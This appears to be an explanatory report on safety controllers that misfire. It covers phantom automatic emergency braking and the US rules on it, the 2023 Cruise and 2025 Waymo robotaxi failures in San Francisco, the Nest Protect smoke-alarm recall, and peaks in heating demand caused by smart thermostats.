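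### What misleads the sensors

A steel plate over a trench in the road returns a strong radar echo even though a car can drive across it. An overpass can do the same where the road rises towards it, because the radar can't measure height well enough to tell that the car will pass underneath. A designer could make the computer ignore echoes from anything that is standing still, but then it would also fail to brake for a broken-down lorry.

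Bends cause a different error. A car parked on the outside of a bend is straight ahead of an approaching driver until the driver turns the wheel. The sensors measure the parked car's position correctly, but the controller predicts the wrong path for the moving car. Guardrails on curves can mislead a controller in the same way. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking magazine, describes comments to US regulators in which truckers listed these guardrails and the shadow of an overpass among the causes of false braking.

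A shadow has no effect on radar, but a camera can mistake it for the edge of a solid object, as it can an image projected onto the road. If the computer brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, the car won't brake for the shadow, and it may not brake for the steel plate, because the camera may not register it as an obstacle. But the camera may also miss a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, and 77 per cent of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to NHTSA. Letting either sensor trigger the brakes will detect more of those pedestrians, but the car will also brake for more shadows.

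### Rare crashes and frequent decisions

Suppose an AEB system decides ten times a second whether to brake. In 10,000 hours of driving, or about 27 years at an hour a day, it makes 10 × 3,600 × 10,000 = 360 million decisions. If one decision in a billion causes a false stop, the driver can expect 0.36 false stops over that time. Few drivers would complain about that, but a million such cars would produce about 13,000 false stops a year.

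Real emergencies are also rare. NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019. With roughly 250 million light vehicles on American roads, that is about one crash per vehicle every 114 years, or 0.24 in the 10,000 hours. Even if the system made only one mistake in a billion decisions and prevented every one of these crashes, 60 per cent of its emergency stops would be false. At one mistake in ten million decisions, the driver would have 36 false stops for the 0.24 crashes prevented. When a danger is rare enough, most alarms are false even if the detector is very accurate, which statisticians call a base-rate problem.

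The 60 per cent figure is too pessimistic in one respect. Drivers avoid many crashes at the last moment, and these near misses never appear in police reports, so an AEB system meets more situations that call for braking than the number of crashes suggests.

Designers can lower the error rate by requiring several detections in a row before the car brakes. If one reading in a thousand is wrong and the errors are independent, three consecutive readings will all be wrong only once in a billion times. But the errors are often not independent. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one image will probably still look like one a tenth of a second later, so the third reading adds little to the first. Each extra reading also delays braking by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

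The main danger of a false stop is a collision from behind, as the 2023 notice that opened an investigation of Volkswagen, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, points out. Usually, though, a false stop only frightens the people in the car. If a car doing 100 km/h brakes to a halt for no reason in 48 metres, a driver following 45 metres behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes just as hard will stop about 3 metres short of it. A loaded truck in the same position, braking at 5 metres per second squared, would need another 26 metres to avoid hitting the car.

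### Defect investigations in the United States

NHTSA has three investigations into automatic emergency braking systems that drivers say braked with nothing in the way. Each began as a preliminary evaluation and became an engineering analysis, a closer study that can lead to a recall. The reports are allegations from owners and manufacturers, and NHTSA had not found a defect when it opened these analyses.

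| Vehicles | Number on the road (estimated) | Reports, one per vehicle | Reports alleging a crash | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks, 2017–2022 | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Engineering analysis opened 23 October 2025 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–2022, and Honda Passport, 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis opened 17 January 2025 |
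| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | Engineering analysis opened 18 December 2024 |

The most serious allegations concern the trucks, which Daimler Trucks North America makes. Thirteen of the reports allege an injury and one involves a death, according to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), although its table lists zero people killed. Daimler answered that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by five miles per hour. Some of the first complaints described trucks stopping completely in their lane. Land Line reported in November 2026 that the investigation was still active.

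The truck file also compares two makes of AEB that Daimler sold on the same models. Three versions of Daimler's own system, Detroit Assurance, had similar rates of reported false braking, while Wabco OnGuard had a significantly lower rate. If bridges, guardrails and nervous drivers explained the reports, the two makes should have had similar rates, so the difference points to the design of the controller. This evidence isn't conclusive, because trucking companies that chose OnGuard may drive on different roads or report problems less often. OnGuard may also have fewer false stops because its threshold for braking is higher, in which case it might miss more real obstacles. The file doesn't compare how often the systems failed to brake when they should have.

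Volkswagen and Honda gave almost the same answer to the complaints, saying that some customers might not have understood the system and its limitations. Many owners said that dealers either could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both of the dealers' replies are plausible even if the owners were right. A dealer who drives the car on another road in different light is unlikely to reproduce an error that depends on a particular shadow or bend. Braking can also be normal, in the sense that the controller followed its program, and still be a false trip.

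NHTSA started with the 2018 and 2019 Volkswagen Atlas, reviewing 264 reports, of which eight alleged an injury and two involved a crash (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2024). It dropped the 2018 model, whose rate was about the same as that of other Volkswagens. The 2019 model had the highest rate of all the Volkswagens compared, and four of its 187 reports concern injuries, according to the document that opened the second stage, also titled *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (NHTSA, 2024).

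The Honda document's table lists three injury incidents, but its text lists two. NHTSA added the 2023 Passport to the investigation during its first year, according to the agency's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025).

In all three files, the reports come from one to two vehicles in every thousand. These figures can't be converted into an error rate, because many drivers who experience a false stop never report it, some who do may have overlooked a real hazard, and a news story about an investigation can prompt more complaints. The figures are better for comparing similar vehicles, as NHTSA did with the Atlas.

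### Tesla's cruise control

The best-known complaints about "phantom braking" concern adaptive cruise control rather than AEB. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after complaints of unexpected slowing with adaptive cruise control on. The driver chooses when to use this function, which regulates the car's speed continuously, as a thermostat regulates temperature. AEB is always ready in the background, and in these cars it sounds an alarm when it intervenes. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes the alleged defect as separate from AEB.

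There were many more complaints than in the AEB cases. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900 cars with complaints, or nearly 4 per cent of those it investigated. Drivers typically said the car had lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many said it had happened on sunny roads with shadows. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

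Tesla had stopped fitting radar to these models in mid-2021 and relied on cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the company's complaint and field data matched the timing of this change. Radar may have been screening out shadows, but the only evidence for this is the timing. Publicity also affected the number of complaints, which rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and several news reports. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

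NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. It had identified no collisions, and it considered the demonstrated hazard low because the gap between the cars and the vehicles behind them did not shrink enough to cause one. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

The contrast with the truck file shows how much a controller's authority over the brakes matters. A car that loses 15 miles per hour in two seconds is braking at about 0.34 g. Full emergency braking is more than twice as hard and can continue until the vehicle stops. The Tesla's driver could also cancel the braking by pressing a pedal, so the controller caused no known crash even though it braked wrongly thousands of times.

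### How many crashes AEB prevents

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, estimated in 2020 that AEB halves rear-end crashes. In 2022 it estimated that systems with pedestrian detection reduce pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent. NHTSA cites both figures in its rule.

Researchers usually estimate how many crashes automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents by comparing vehicles already on the road with and without it, rather than by running randomised trials, so the two groups of owners may drive differently. Such differences are unlikely to explain a halving of rear-end crashes, but they could explain a larger share of the reduction in pedestrian crashes, which is about half as large.

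In a crash caused by false braking, a following vehicle hits the one with AEB, so studies that count only crashes in which the equipped vehicle runs into something leave it out. A rough calculation can compare these crashes with the ones AEB prevents. The investigations of Honda and Volkswagen cover about 396,000 vehicles. At the national rate, these would have some 3,500 rear-end crashes a year without AEB, and a system of average quality would prevent about half of those, or 1,700 a year. The two investigation files contain four alleged crashes over several years. If drivers had reported only one such crash in a hundred, the true number would be 400, still well below the number prevented. The calculation doesn't apply to Daimler's trucks, because the effect sizes and crash rates are for cars.

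The false stops therefore don't justify removing AEB from these cars. But an owner whose car brakes for nothing may switch the system off, where the maker allows it, and lose its benefit. A company that could reduce false stops without missing real obstacles would have no excuse not to, even if AEB does more good than harm on average.

### The US standard

Carmakers first fitted AEB widely under a voluntary commitment. In March 2016, 20 manufacturers with more than 99 per cent of the US market promised to make it standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022. The commitment covered only low speeds, but NHTSA says the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above 40 km/h. It estimates that a stricter requirement would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

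That requirement is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024. It applies to cars, vans and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms). NHTSA (2024) sets out its main provisions:

- AEB must work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians.
- On a test track, at speeds of up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the dummy vehicle or pedestrian at all.
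- The car must pass two tests for false activation.
- It must warn the driver when AEB is not working properly, including when dirt or something else blocks a sensor.

Carmakers may not install a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, although the system may deactivate itself in certain situations.

The 100 km/h limit applies when the driver brakes, but not hard enough. The 2023 proposal set the limit at 80 km/h for cases where the driver doesn't brake at all. NHTSA tests pedestrian detection in both daylight and darkness.

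The standard has two false-activation tests, and the car approaches at 80 km/h in both. One uses a steel trench plate lying in the road, and the other has the car drive between two stationary vehicles. Any automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. Braking at just under 0.25 g for one second slows a car by about 9 km/h, so the standard permits a brief, mild false activation of the kind Daimler describes, but not an emergency stop.

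These tests catch a controller that reliably mistakes a plate or a parked car for an obstacle ahead. They don't cover shadows, overpasses or guardrails, and a handful of track runs is too few to tell whether a system makes one mistake in a million decisions or one in a billion.

### The carmakers' objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, petitioned NHTSA to soften the standard, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports-car maker called Glickenhaus. They objected mainly to the ban on any contact, and wanted to allow contact at up to 10 km/h because an impact at that speed does little harm. They also asked for repeated attempts, so that a car would pass if it avoided the dummy in, for example, five runs out of seven.

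A car that avoids the dummy in 95 per cent of runs has a 99.6 per cent chance of avoiding it in at least five out of seven runs, but only a 70 per cent chance of avoiding it in all seven. The Alliance pointed to NHTSA's own research on three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, in which the time to collision when the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres in that time, which is enough to turn a near miss into contact.

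A carmaker that is not allowed to fail even once needs a margin, and the easiest way to get one is to make the car brake earlier. Earlier braking causes more false activations, especially at speeds where the driver could still steer clear. The no-contact rule therefore encourages designers to make cars brake early, and the two false-activation tests only weakly discourage it.

NHTSA rejected both requests. One car in its 2023 tests had met the requirements, even though its maker had not designed it to meet them and it cost less than the average new car. The Alliance replied that even this car had not avoided contact in every run of the hardest test. NHTSA also cited IIHS tests in which 10 per cent of the 2023 models and 56 per cent of the 2024 models avoided a stationary vehicle in every run when approaching it at 70 km/h. It argued that the law allows it to set standards that force manufacturers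 to develop better technology, so no existing car had to meet every requirement. It concluded that compliance by September 2029 was practicable.

### A proposal to wait until 2031

Two years later NHTSA was more pessimistic, and on 24 November 2026 it proposed to move the deadline for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The extension is still only a proposal, despite the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins, explains that the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. A court challenge to the standard is on hold in the meantime.

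Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that AEB still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In the notice, which Land Line quotes, the agency worries that manufacturers may be unable to certify some vehicles and so be barred from selling them. The agency thus largely accepts the carmakers' argument about the timetable. The proposal would also clarify the tolerances for test speeds and add a procedure for checking that AEB detects its own malfunctions.

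Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and law-enforcement groups and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary. In the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), its president, Cathy Chase, argues that the industry already had more than five years, that 90 per cent of new cars have some form of AEB, and that 39,254 people died in US motor vehicle crashes in 2024. She also finds it odd that the same department is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

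The 90 per cent figure doesn't resolve NHTSA's concern, because a car can have AEB and still fail at 100 km/h or in the dark. Her point about lives is stronger, since at NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year, a two-year delay could lead to about 700 more deaths over time. The actual number would probably be lower, because carmakers will keep improving their systems before the deadline, but the agency's announcement gives no estimate.

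FMVSS 127 does not cover heavy trucks, but *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023), from NHTSA and the trucking regulator FMCSA, proposed a similar requirement for them. Regulators had planned a supplementary proposal for 2026. Lewie Pugh of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association told a House committee in 2024 that a system that works on a car may not work on an 80,000-pound truck. The liquid in a tanker moves when the driver brakes, so a tanker has to stop differently from a trailer full of paper towels.

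Pugh's example is a good reason to test AEB with different loads, but a weaker one for doing without AEB, because a truck that fails to brake for stopped traffic can kill several people at once. Truckers have better evidence in the Daimler file, which contains far more alleged crashes per vehicle than the files on cars.

In its 2026 proposal, NHTSA asks for data on false activations, the dangers of unexpected braking, and whether the standard is practicable. Carmakers hold most of these records. The most useful ones would show both the false stops and the missed obstacles for a single system over the same distance.

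## Robotaxis in situations nobody had planned for: San Francisco, 2023 and 2025

If an ordinary car stops itself by mistake, the driver can press the accelerator and carry on. A robotaxi has no driver, so it needs a stored rule for what to do after a crash or a failure. In October 2023 a robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her along the street because its controller made it pull over. In December 2025 another company's robotaxis stopped in the road during a power cut to wait for remote staff, and some blocked firefighters.

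### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

Engineers call a driverless car's safe state a minimal risk condition, and the movement that brings it there a minimal risk manoeuvre. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the word "minimal" is misleading, because the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and another action might carry less risk.

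Stopping in the lane requires little from the sensors, and it is safer if someone is lying under the car. But another vehicle may hit the stopped car, or the car may block an ambulance. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to move again, which requires working steering, an accurate map and a correct estimate of what is beside, in front of and underneath it. It may not have these just after a crash.

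Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ranked malfunctions by how much driving ability the car had left. Cruise (2024) included the ranking in a filing with California's utilities commission:

| Degraded state | Remaining ability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Full, with stricter limits if needed | Finish the trip and return for repair |
| 3 | Reduced | Pull over to a safe place and park |
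| 4 | Backup driving functions | Slow down gradually while steering out of intersections and other risky places |
| 5 | Main driving functions lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

A second rule covered collisions. The controller estimated how severe the impact was, partly from what the car had hit and which side of the car was struck. After a frontal impact with a pedestrian, the car was to make an emergency stop. After a side impact, which the controller ranked as less severe, it was to move to the outermost lane and stop. The rule was reasonable as long as the controller identified the correct side.

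### The collision of 2 October 2023

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the collision for Cruise from the car's recordings, and Cruise published the analysis with parts blacked out. At about 9.29 pm, a Cruise car with no passengers and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She got past the Cruise car's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

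| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk, with the Cruise car at about 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, with the car at about 22 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.5 metres from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The controller commands braking and steering at 31 km/h |
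| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | The controller detects a wheel problem and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane. A neural network had correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The controller then predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that could lead to a collision between them, but it checked only whether either path conflicted with the car's own path. After the Nissan hit her, the controller tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked because it detected occupied space ahead, which it treated as a possible person.

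Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had begun braking when she landed. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 4.2 metres to stop from that speed, which leaves roughly 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond. A human driver could hardly have stopped in time, because Exponent estimates that drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect.

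Exponent's own figures suggest that the Cruise car could have stopped in time if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, although Exponent also suggests that it might still have hit her. At the time of that collision, the Cruise car was travelling at 28 km/h and was more than 20 metres from the point where it later hit her. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 4 metres. Its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and cameras gave it enough time, but its controller had no rule to brake for a crash in the next lane.

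### Why the car moved again

The front bumper struck the woman, but the controller registered a side impact. It inferred the point of impact from the tracked object's position just before contact. The car's body hid most of her from the lidar, leaving only one raised leg in view, bent outwards towards the next lane. The controller therefore calculated that she was beside the car and selected a pullover instead of an emergency stop.

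The car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere better to go, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the controller rejected that position. If the car had identified the collision side correctly, or if the map had been right, it would probably have stayed there.

Instead, the car dragged her for about 6 metres (20 feet) at up to 12 km/h (7.7 mph). A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The controller briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person. Her body resisted the movement, a wheel began to spin, and the traction control reacted 3.8 seconds after the impact. Two seconds later, a mismatch in the wheels' rotation put the car into a degraded state, and it stopped.

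A protective function for mechanical faults thus ended the dragging without identifying its cause. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. He adds that the car slowed gradually in this state, although Exponent describes an immediate stop.

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona, who could advise its cars, connected within about five seconds of the impact. One of them saw the car already pulling over, after it had stood still for only a twentieth of a second. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

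Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident. The components worked as specified, but the specification did not cover a person under the car. Koopman recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for remote staff, and not move until the controller has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. A short wait could be dangerous on a motorway, but this street had a speed limit of 40 km/h.

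Koopman suspects that public criticism may have encouraged Cruise to keep its cars moving. In the months before, stranded Cruise cars had blocked traffic and emergency crews, and in August a long line of them clogged streets in North Beach. Exponent's published analysis neither confirms his suspicion nor rules it out.

On 7 November 2023 Cruise filed a recall of the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, Cruise said the defect could make a car try to pull over when it should stay still, after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the software.

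The day after the collision, Cruise's representatives did not tell state and federal regulators about the dragging. They relied on a video instead, but connection problems probably kept some of the regulators from seeing all of it. Cruise stresses that the law firm it hired found no proof of an intent to mislead. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise later stopped operating.

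### The power cut of 20 December 2025

By late 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had more than 2,500 robotaxis in five American metropolitan areas. On 20 December a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm its assessment of the situation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that these requests rose sharply and created a backlog. Cars waited for answers in already congested streets. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

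About 70 people were on duty at any one time to help Waymo's worldwide fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. An invented example shows how quickly such a team can fall behind. Suppose each request takes a minute, so that 70 people can answer 70 requests a minute. On a normal day, 40 requests arrive each minute, and hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut slightly more than doubles that number to 90, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will wait more than eight minutes.

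Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles every car separately.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some of the stops may have happened away from dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The count of stoppages is more plausible, because one car could stall several times, and 1,500 separate cars would have been well over half of a fleet that Waymo divided among five areas.

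People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two of them. SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

At 5.46 pm the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from reaching an active fire. The company paused its service at 6 pm, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), an account of their messages. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups. At 8.24 pm the chief executive told Lurie that the places he had reported were clear and that her staff had cleared them before 7 pm.

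Waymo's telephone line for emergency crews had a backlog too. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, said dispatchers had called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The city therefore had no quick way to tell Waymo which cars to move first.

CBS News reports an additional cause, that the power cut disabled 5G mobile service and the cars lost contact with the company. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the broadcaster that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection but that regulators had required one. Waymo mentions only the backlog of requests. Both problems may have contributed, since a weak connection would also have delayed the answers, but the backlog has better support because Waymo admitted it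 against its own interest.

### When to ask for help

In both episodes, people could assist the cars remotely. Cruise's controller misclassified a collision and acted before anyone could correct it. Waymo's cars had mostly interpreted the dark traffic signals correctly, but many still requested confirmation and waited in the road. Each request was harmless on its own, but so many cars responded this way that they overloaded the staff they all depended on.

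Koopman's advice to wait for remote staff after a collision need not lead to a repeat of December 2025, because far fewer cars would need help at once. Collisions are rare and happen to one or two cars at a time, so a team of 70 can look at each of them immediately. A power cut affects hundreds of cars within minutes, but they all need much the same decision, so someone can make it once for the whole fleet.

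Waymo's main change does roughly that. It announced a software update that gives every car information about regional power cuts, so that the cars can cross dark intersections "more decisively". With fewer requests from the cars, the staff should have more time for difficult cases. But they will also have fewer chances to correct a car's mistakes, and a false report of a power cut could cause errors across the whole fleet. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for emergency crews.

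The update deals with dark traffic lights, but an earthquake could also damage roads, fill the streets with people and interrupt the mobile network. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for a catastrophic failure. Backup staff would shorten the queue, but they could not help a car that had lost its connection.

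### Hearings and new incidents in 2026

At a state hearing in January, Waymo acknowledged that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". It would not say how many cars had stalled, because it considered the figure a trade secret, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The figure of nearly 1,600 stoppages became public at a city hearing on 2 March. Waymo apologised at that hearing for being so hard to reach and promised changes, but the city's supervisors were not satisfied, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*.

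Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations. Lurie then asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards for how robotaxis operate during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month a federal lawmaker took up the problem, and *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed national standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already said after the power cut that it was drafting rules for remote drivers.

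In November heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco up to three feet (90 centimetres) deep, and several Waymo cars stalled, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Stopping in front of deep water may be right for the car and its passengers, but it blocks the lane. The update for power cuts would not have helped with this.

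### What the episodes say about crash rates

Neither episode shows whether robotaxis crash more or less often than human drivers. Maxwell (2026) reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that Waymo publicises data in which its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. Maxwell also describes a CNN investigation that found the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but create others, such as disruptions to emergency crews and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

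Such a comparison divides the number of crashes by the distance driven, for robotaxis and for people. To be fair, it should use human drivers in the same cities and on the same kinds of street, because crashes per mile differ between a motorway and a crowded city centre. It should also count the same kinds of crash for both. People often don't report a scraped bumper to the police, whereas NHTSA requires robotaxi operators to report their crashes, so comparing minor crashes can make robotaxis look worse than they are. Serious injuries seldom go unrecorded, so they are a better basis for comparison.

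An average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or exhausted, and people in older cars without automatic emergency braking. A robotaxi can be safer than this average and still be no safer than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the result. Outside researchers can check it properly only if they have the crash records, the distances driven on each kind of street and the method used to calculate the human benchmark.

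A single accident provides very little information about a rate. Cruise described the collision of October 2023 as its cars' first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One such event in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 0.9 million miles and one in about 200 million. NHTSA's investigation began with two reports of crashes involving pedestrians, so even the count depends on how such an event is defined.

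A crash rate counts a stopped robotaxi only if somebody runs into it. The comparison would therefore leave out the 40-minute ambulance delay in December 2025, even if the delay had harmed the patient. A fuller assessment would report such delays alongside the injuries that robotaxis prevent.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, and 39,254 people died in traffic crashes in 2024, which is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. In December 2025 Waymo said its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. Average traffic would produce about one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet no safer than average could have none by chance. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was below average.

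## Household devices: smoke alarms, thermostats and solar inverters

Controllers in homes are harder to correct than those in Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo runs its whole fleet, so it could change how the cars treat dark traffic lights with one software update. The owners of household devices rarely know the settings, and many of the devices are not online. Hundreds of thousands of homes can also have devices with the same mistake. One make of smoke alarm could stay silent in a real fire, thermostats have switched on the heating in many houses in the same minute, and German solar inverters were set to disconnect at the same grid frequency.

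### A smoke alarm that a wave could silence

Smoke alarms often go off when someone burns toast, and people who tire of this sometimes take the battery out. Nest Labs, a maker of connected household devices that Google bought in 2014, offered an alternative in its Nest Protect alarm. A feature called Nest Wave let users silence some alerts by waving an arm vigorously near the alarm.

But people also move about near a fire, and may fan the smoke away, pull on a coat or run past the alarm to fetch a child. CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) warned that activity near the alarm during a fire could prevent it from sounding immediately. Even with a working smoke sensor, the controller could register the movement as a command and hold back the alarm, which would be a missed trip or, at best, a late one.

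Nest recognised the problem and stopped selling the alarm in April 2014, according to a news agency report in ABC7 Chicago's *Nest recalling 440K smoke alarms for safety risk* (2014). That month, the company warned that a "unique combination of circumstances" could accidentally disable the alarm (Silicon UK, 2014). The official recall on 21 May covered about 440,000 alarms, sold in shops and online since November 2013 for about $130 each. All had left the factory with Nest Wave switched on.

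Nest had received no reports of incidents, injuries or damage, but this is weak evidence that the fault was harmless. Each year the fire service attends a fire in roughly one American home in 350. If the 440,000 alarms had been in use for three months on average, each in a different home, about 300 of those homes would have had such a fire in that time. A fault that delayed the alarm in one fire in a hundred would have done so about three times, and the people involved might not have noticed the delay.

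Nest repaired the alarms with a software update that disabled the feature. Alarms that were online and linked to a Nest account received it automatically. Other owners had to connect their alarms first, and an alarm that never went online kept the feature. Owners could also get a refund.

Nest Wave too readily let an ambiguous signal, a wave of the hand, silence a smoke alarm. A button on the alarm is safer, because someone fleeing a fire is unlikely to press it by accident. A designer could also let a wave silence the alarm only while the smoke is thin, or only for a few seconds. Disabling the feature was the surest remedy, but it removed an easy way to stop a false alarm, and some owners may have gone back to taking out the batteries.

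### Thermostats that start heating together

A programmable thermostat can lower its set point at night and raise it again before the household gets up. This saves energy because a cooler house loses less heat, but it can also make many heaters run at the same time. When a thousand thermostats each hold a steady temperature, they switch their heaters on and off at different moments, so only some run at any one time. If all the thermostats raise their set points at 6 am, every heater comes on and runs until its house is warm.

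Suppose each of 1,000 houses has a heat pump that draws 5 kilowatts and has to run 40 per cent of the time to hold the temperature. Together they draw about 2,000 kilowatts on average. If all the thermostats are set to raise the temperature at 6 am, their common response is to run every heat pump at once, which draws 5,000 kilowatts. Each thermostat has worked correctly and each house has used less energy overnight, but the local grid has to carry two and a half times the usual load from heat pumps.

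*Unintended Consequences of Smart Thermostats in the Transition to Electrified Heating* (2022), by Lee and Zhang of Cornell University, looked for this effect in records that owners of ecobee thermostats had volunteered to share. The records came from 2,200 customers in New York, according to Rives (2022). They captured the automatic temperature changes at night, which earlier estimates of heating demand had not.

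The average morning peak in heating demand was 40 per cent higher than earlier estimates, according to the paper, as quoted by Utility Dive. Lee and Zhang attribute the difference to heating systems recovering from the lower night-time temperature. Slashdot's *Smart Thermostats Inadvertently Strain Electric Power Grids* (2022) reposted a summary that gives the increase as nearly 50 per cent, but the lower figure comes from the paper itself. According to the summary, if hundreds of homes start heating at 6 am, demand on the grid peaks at 6.05.

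The 40 per cent figure comes from comparing thermostat records with estimates made by other methods, not from comparing the same houses with and without a schedule. People who volunteer their data may also heat their homes differently from their neighbours, so the size of the effect is less certain than its cause.

The peak was also in heat demand, which differs from electricity demand. Zhang told Utility Dive that the grid did not have this problem yet, because few homes had heat pumps. He expects the problem to grow as more homes switch to electric heating. New York's grid operator expects its highest demand to move from summer to winter in the mid-2030s. At 6 am in a New York winter, daylight is about an hour away, so solar power cannot meet the extra demand.

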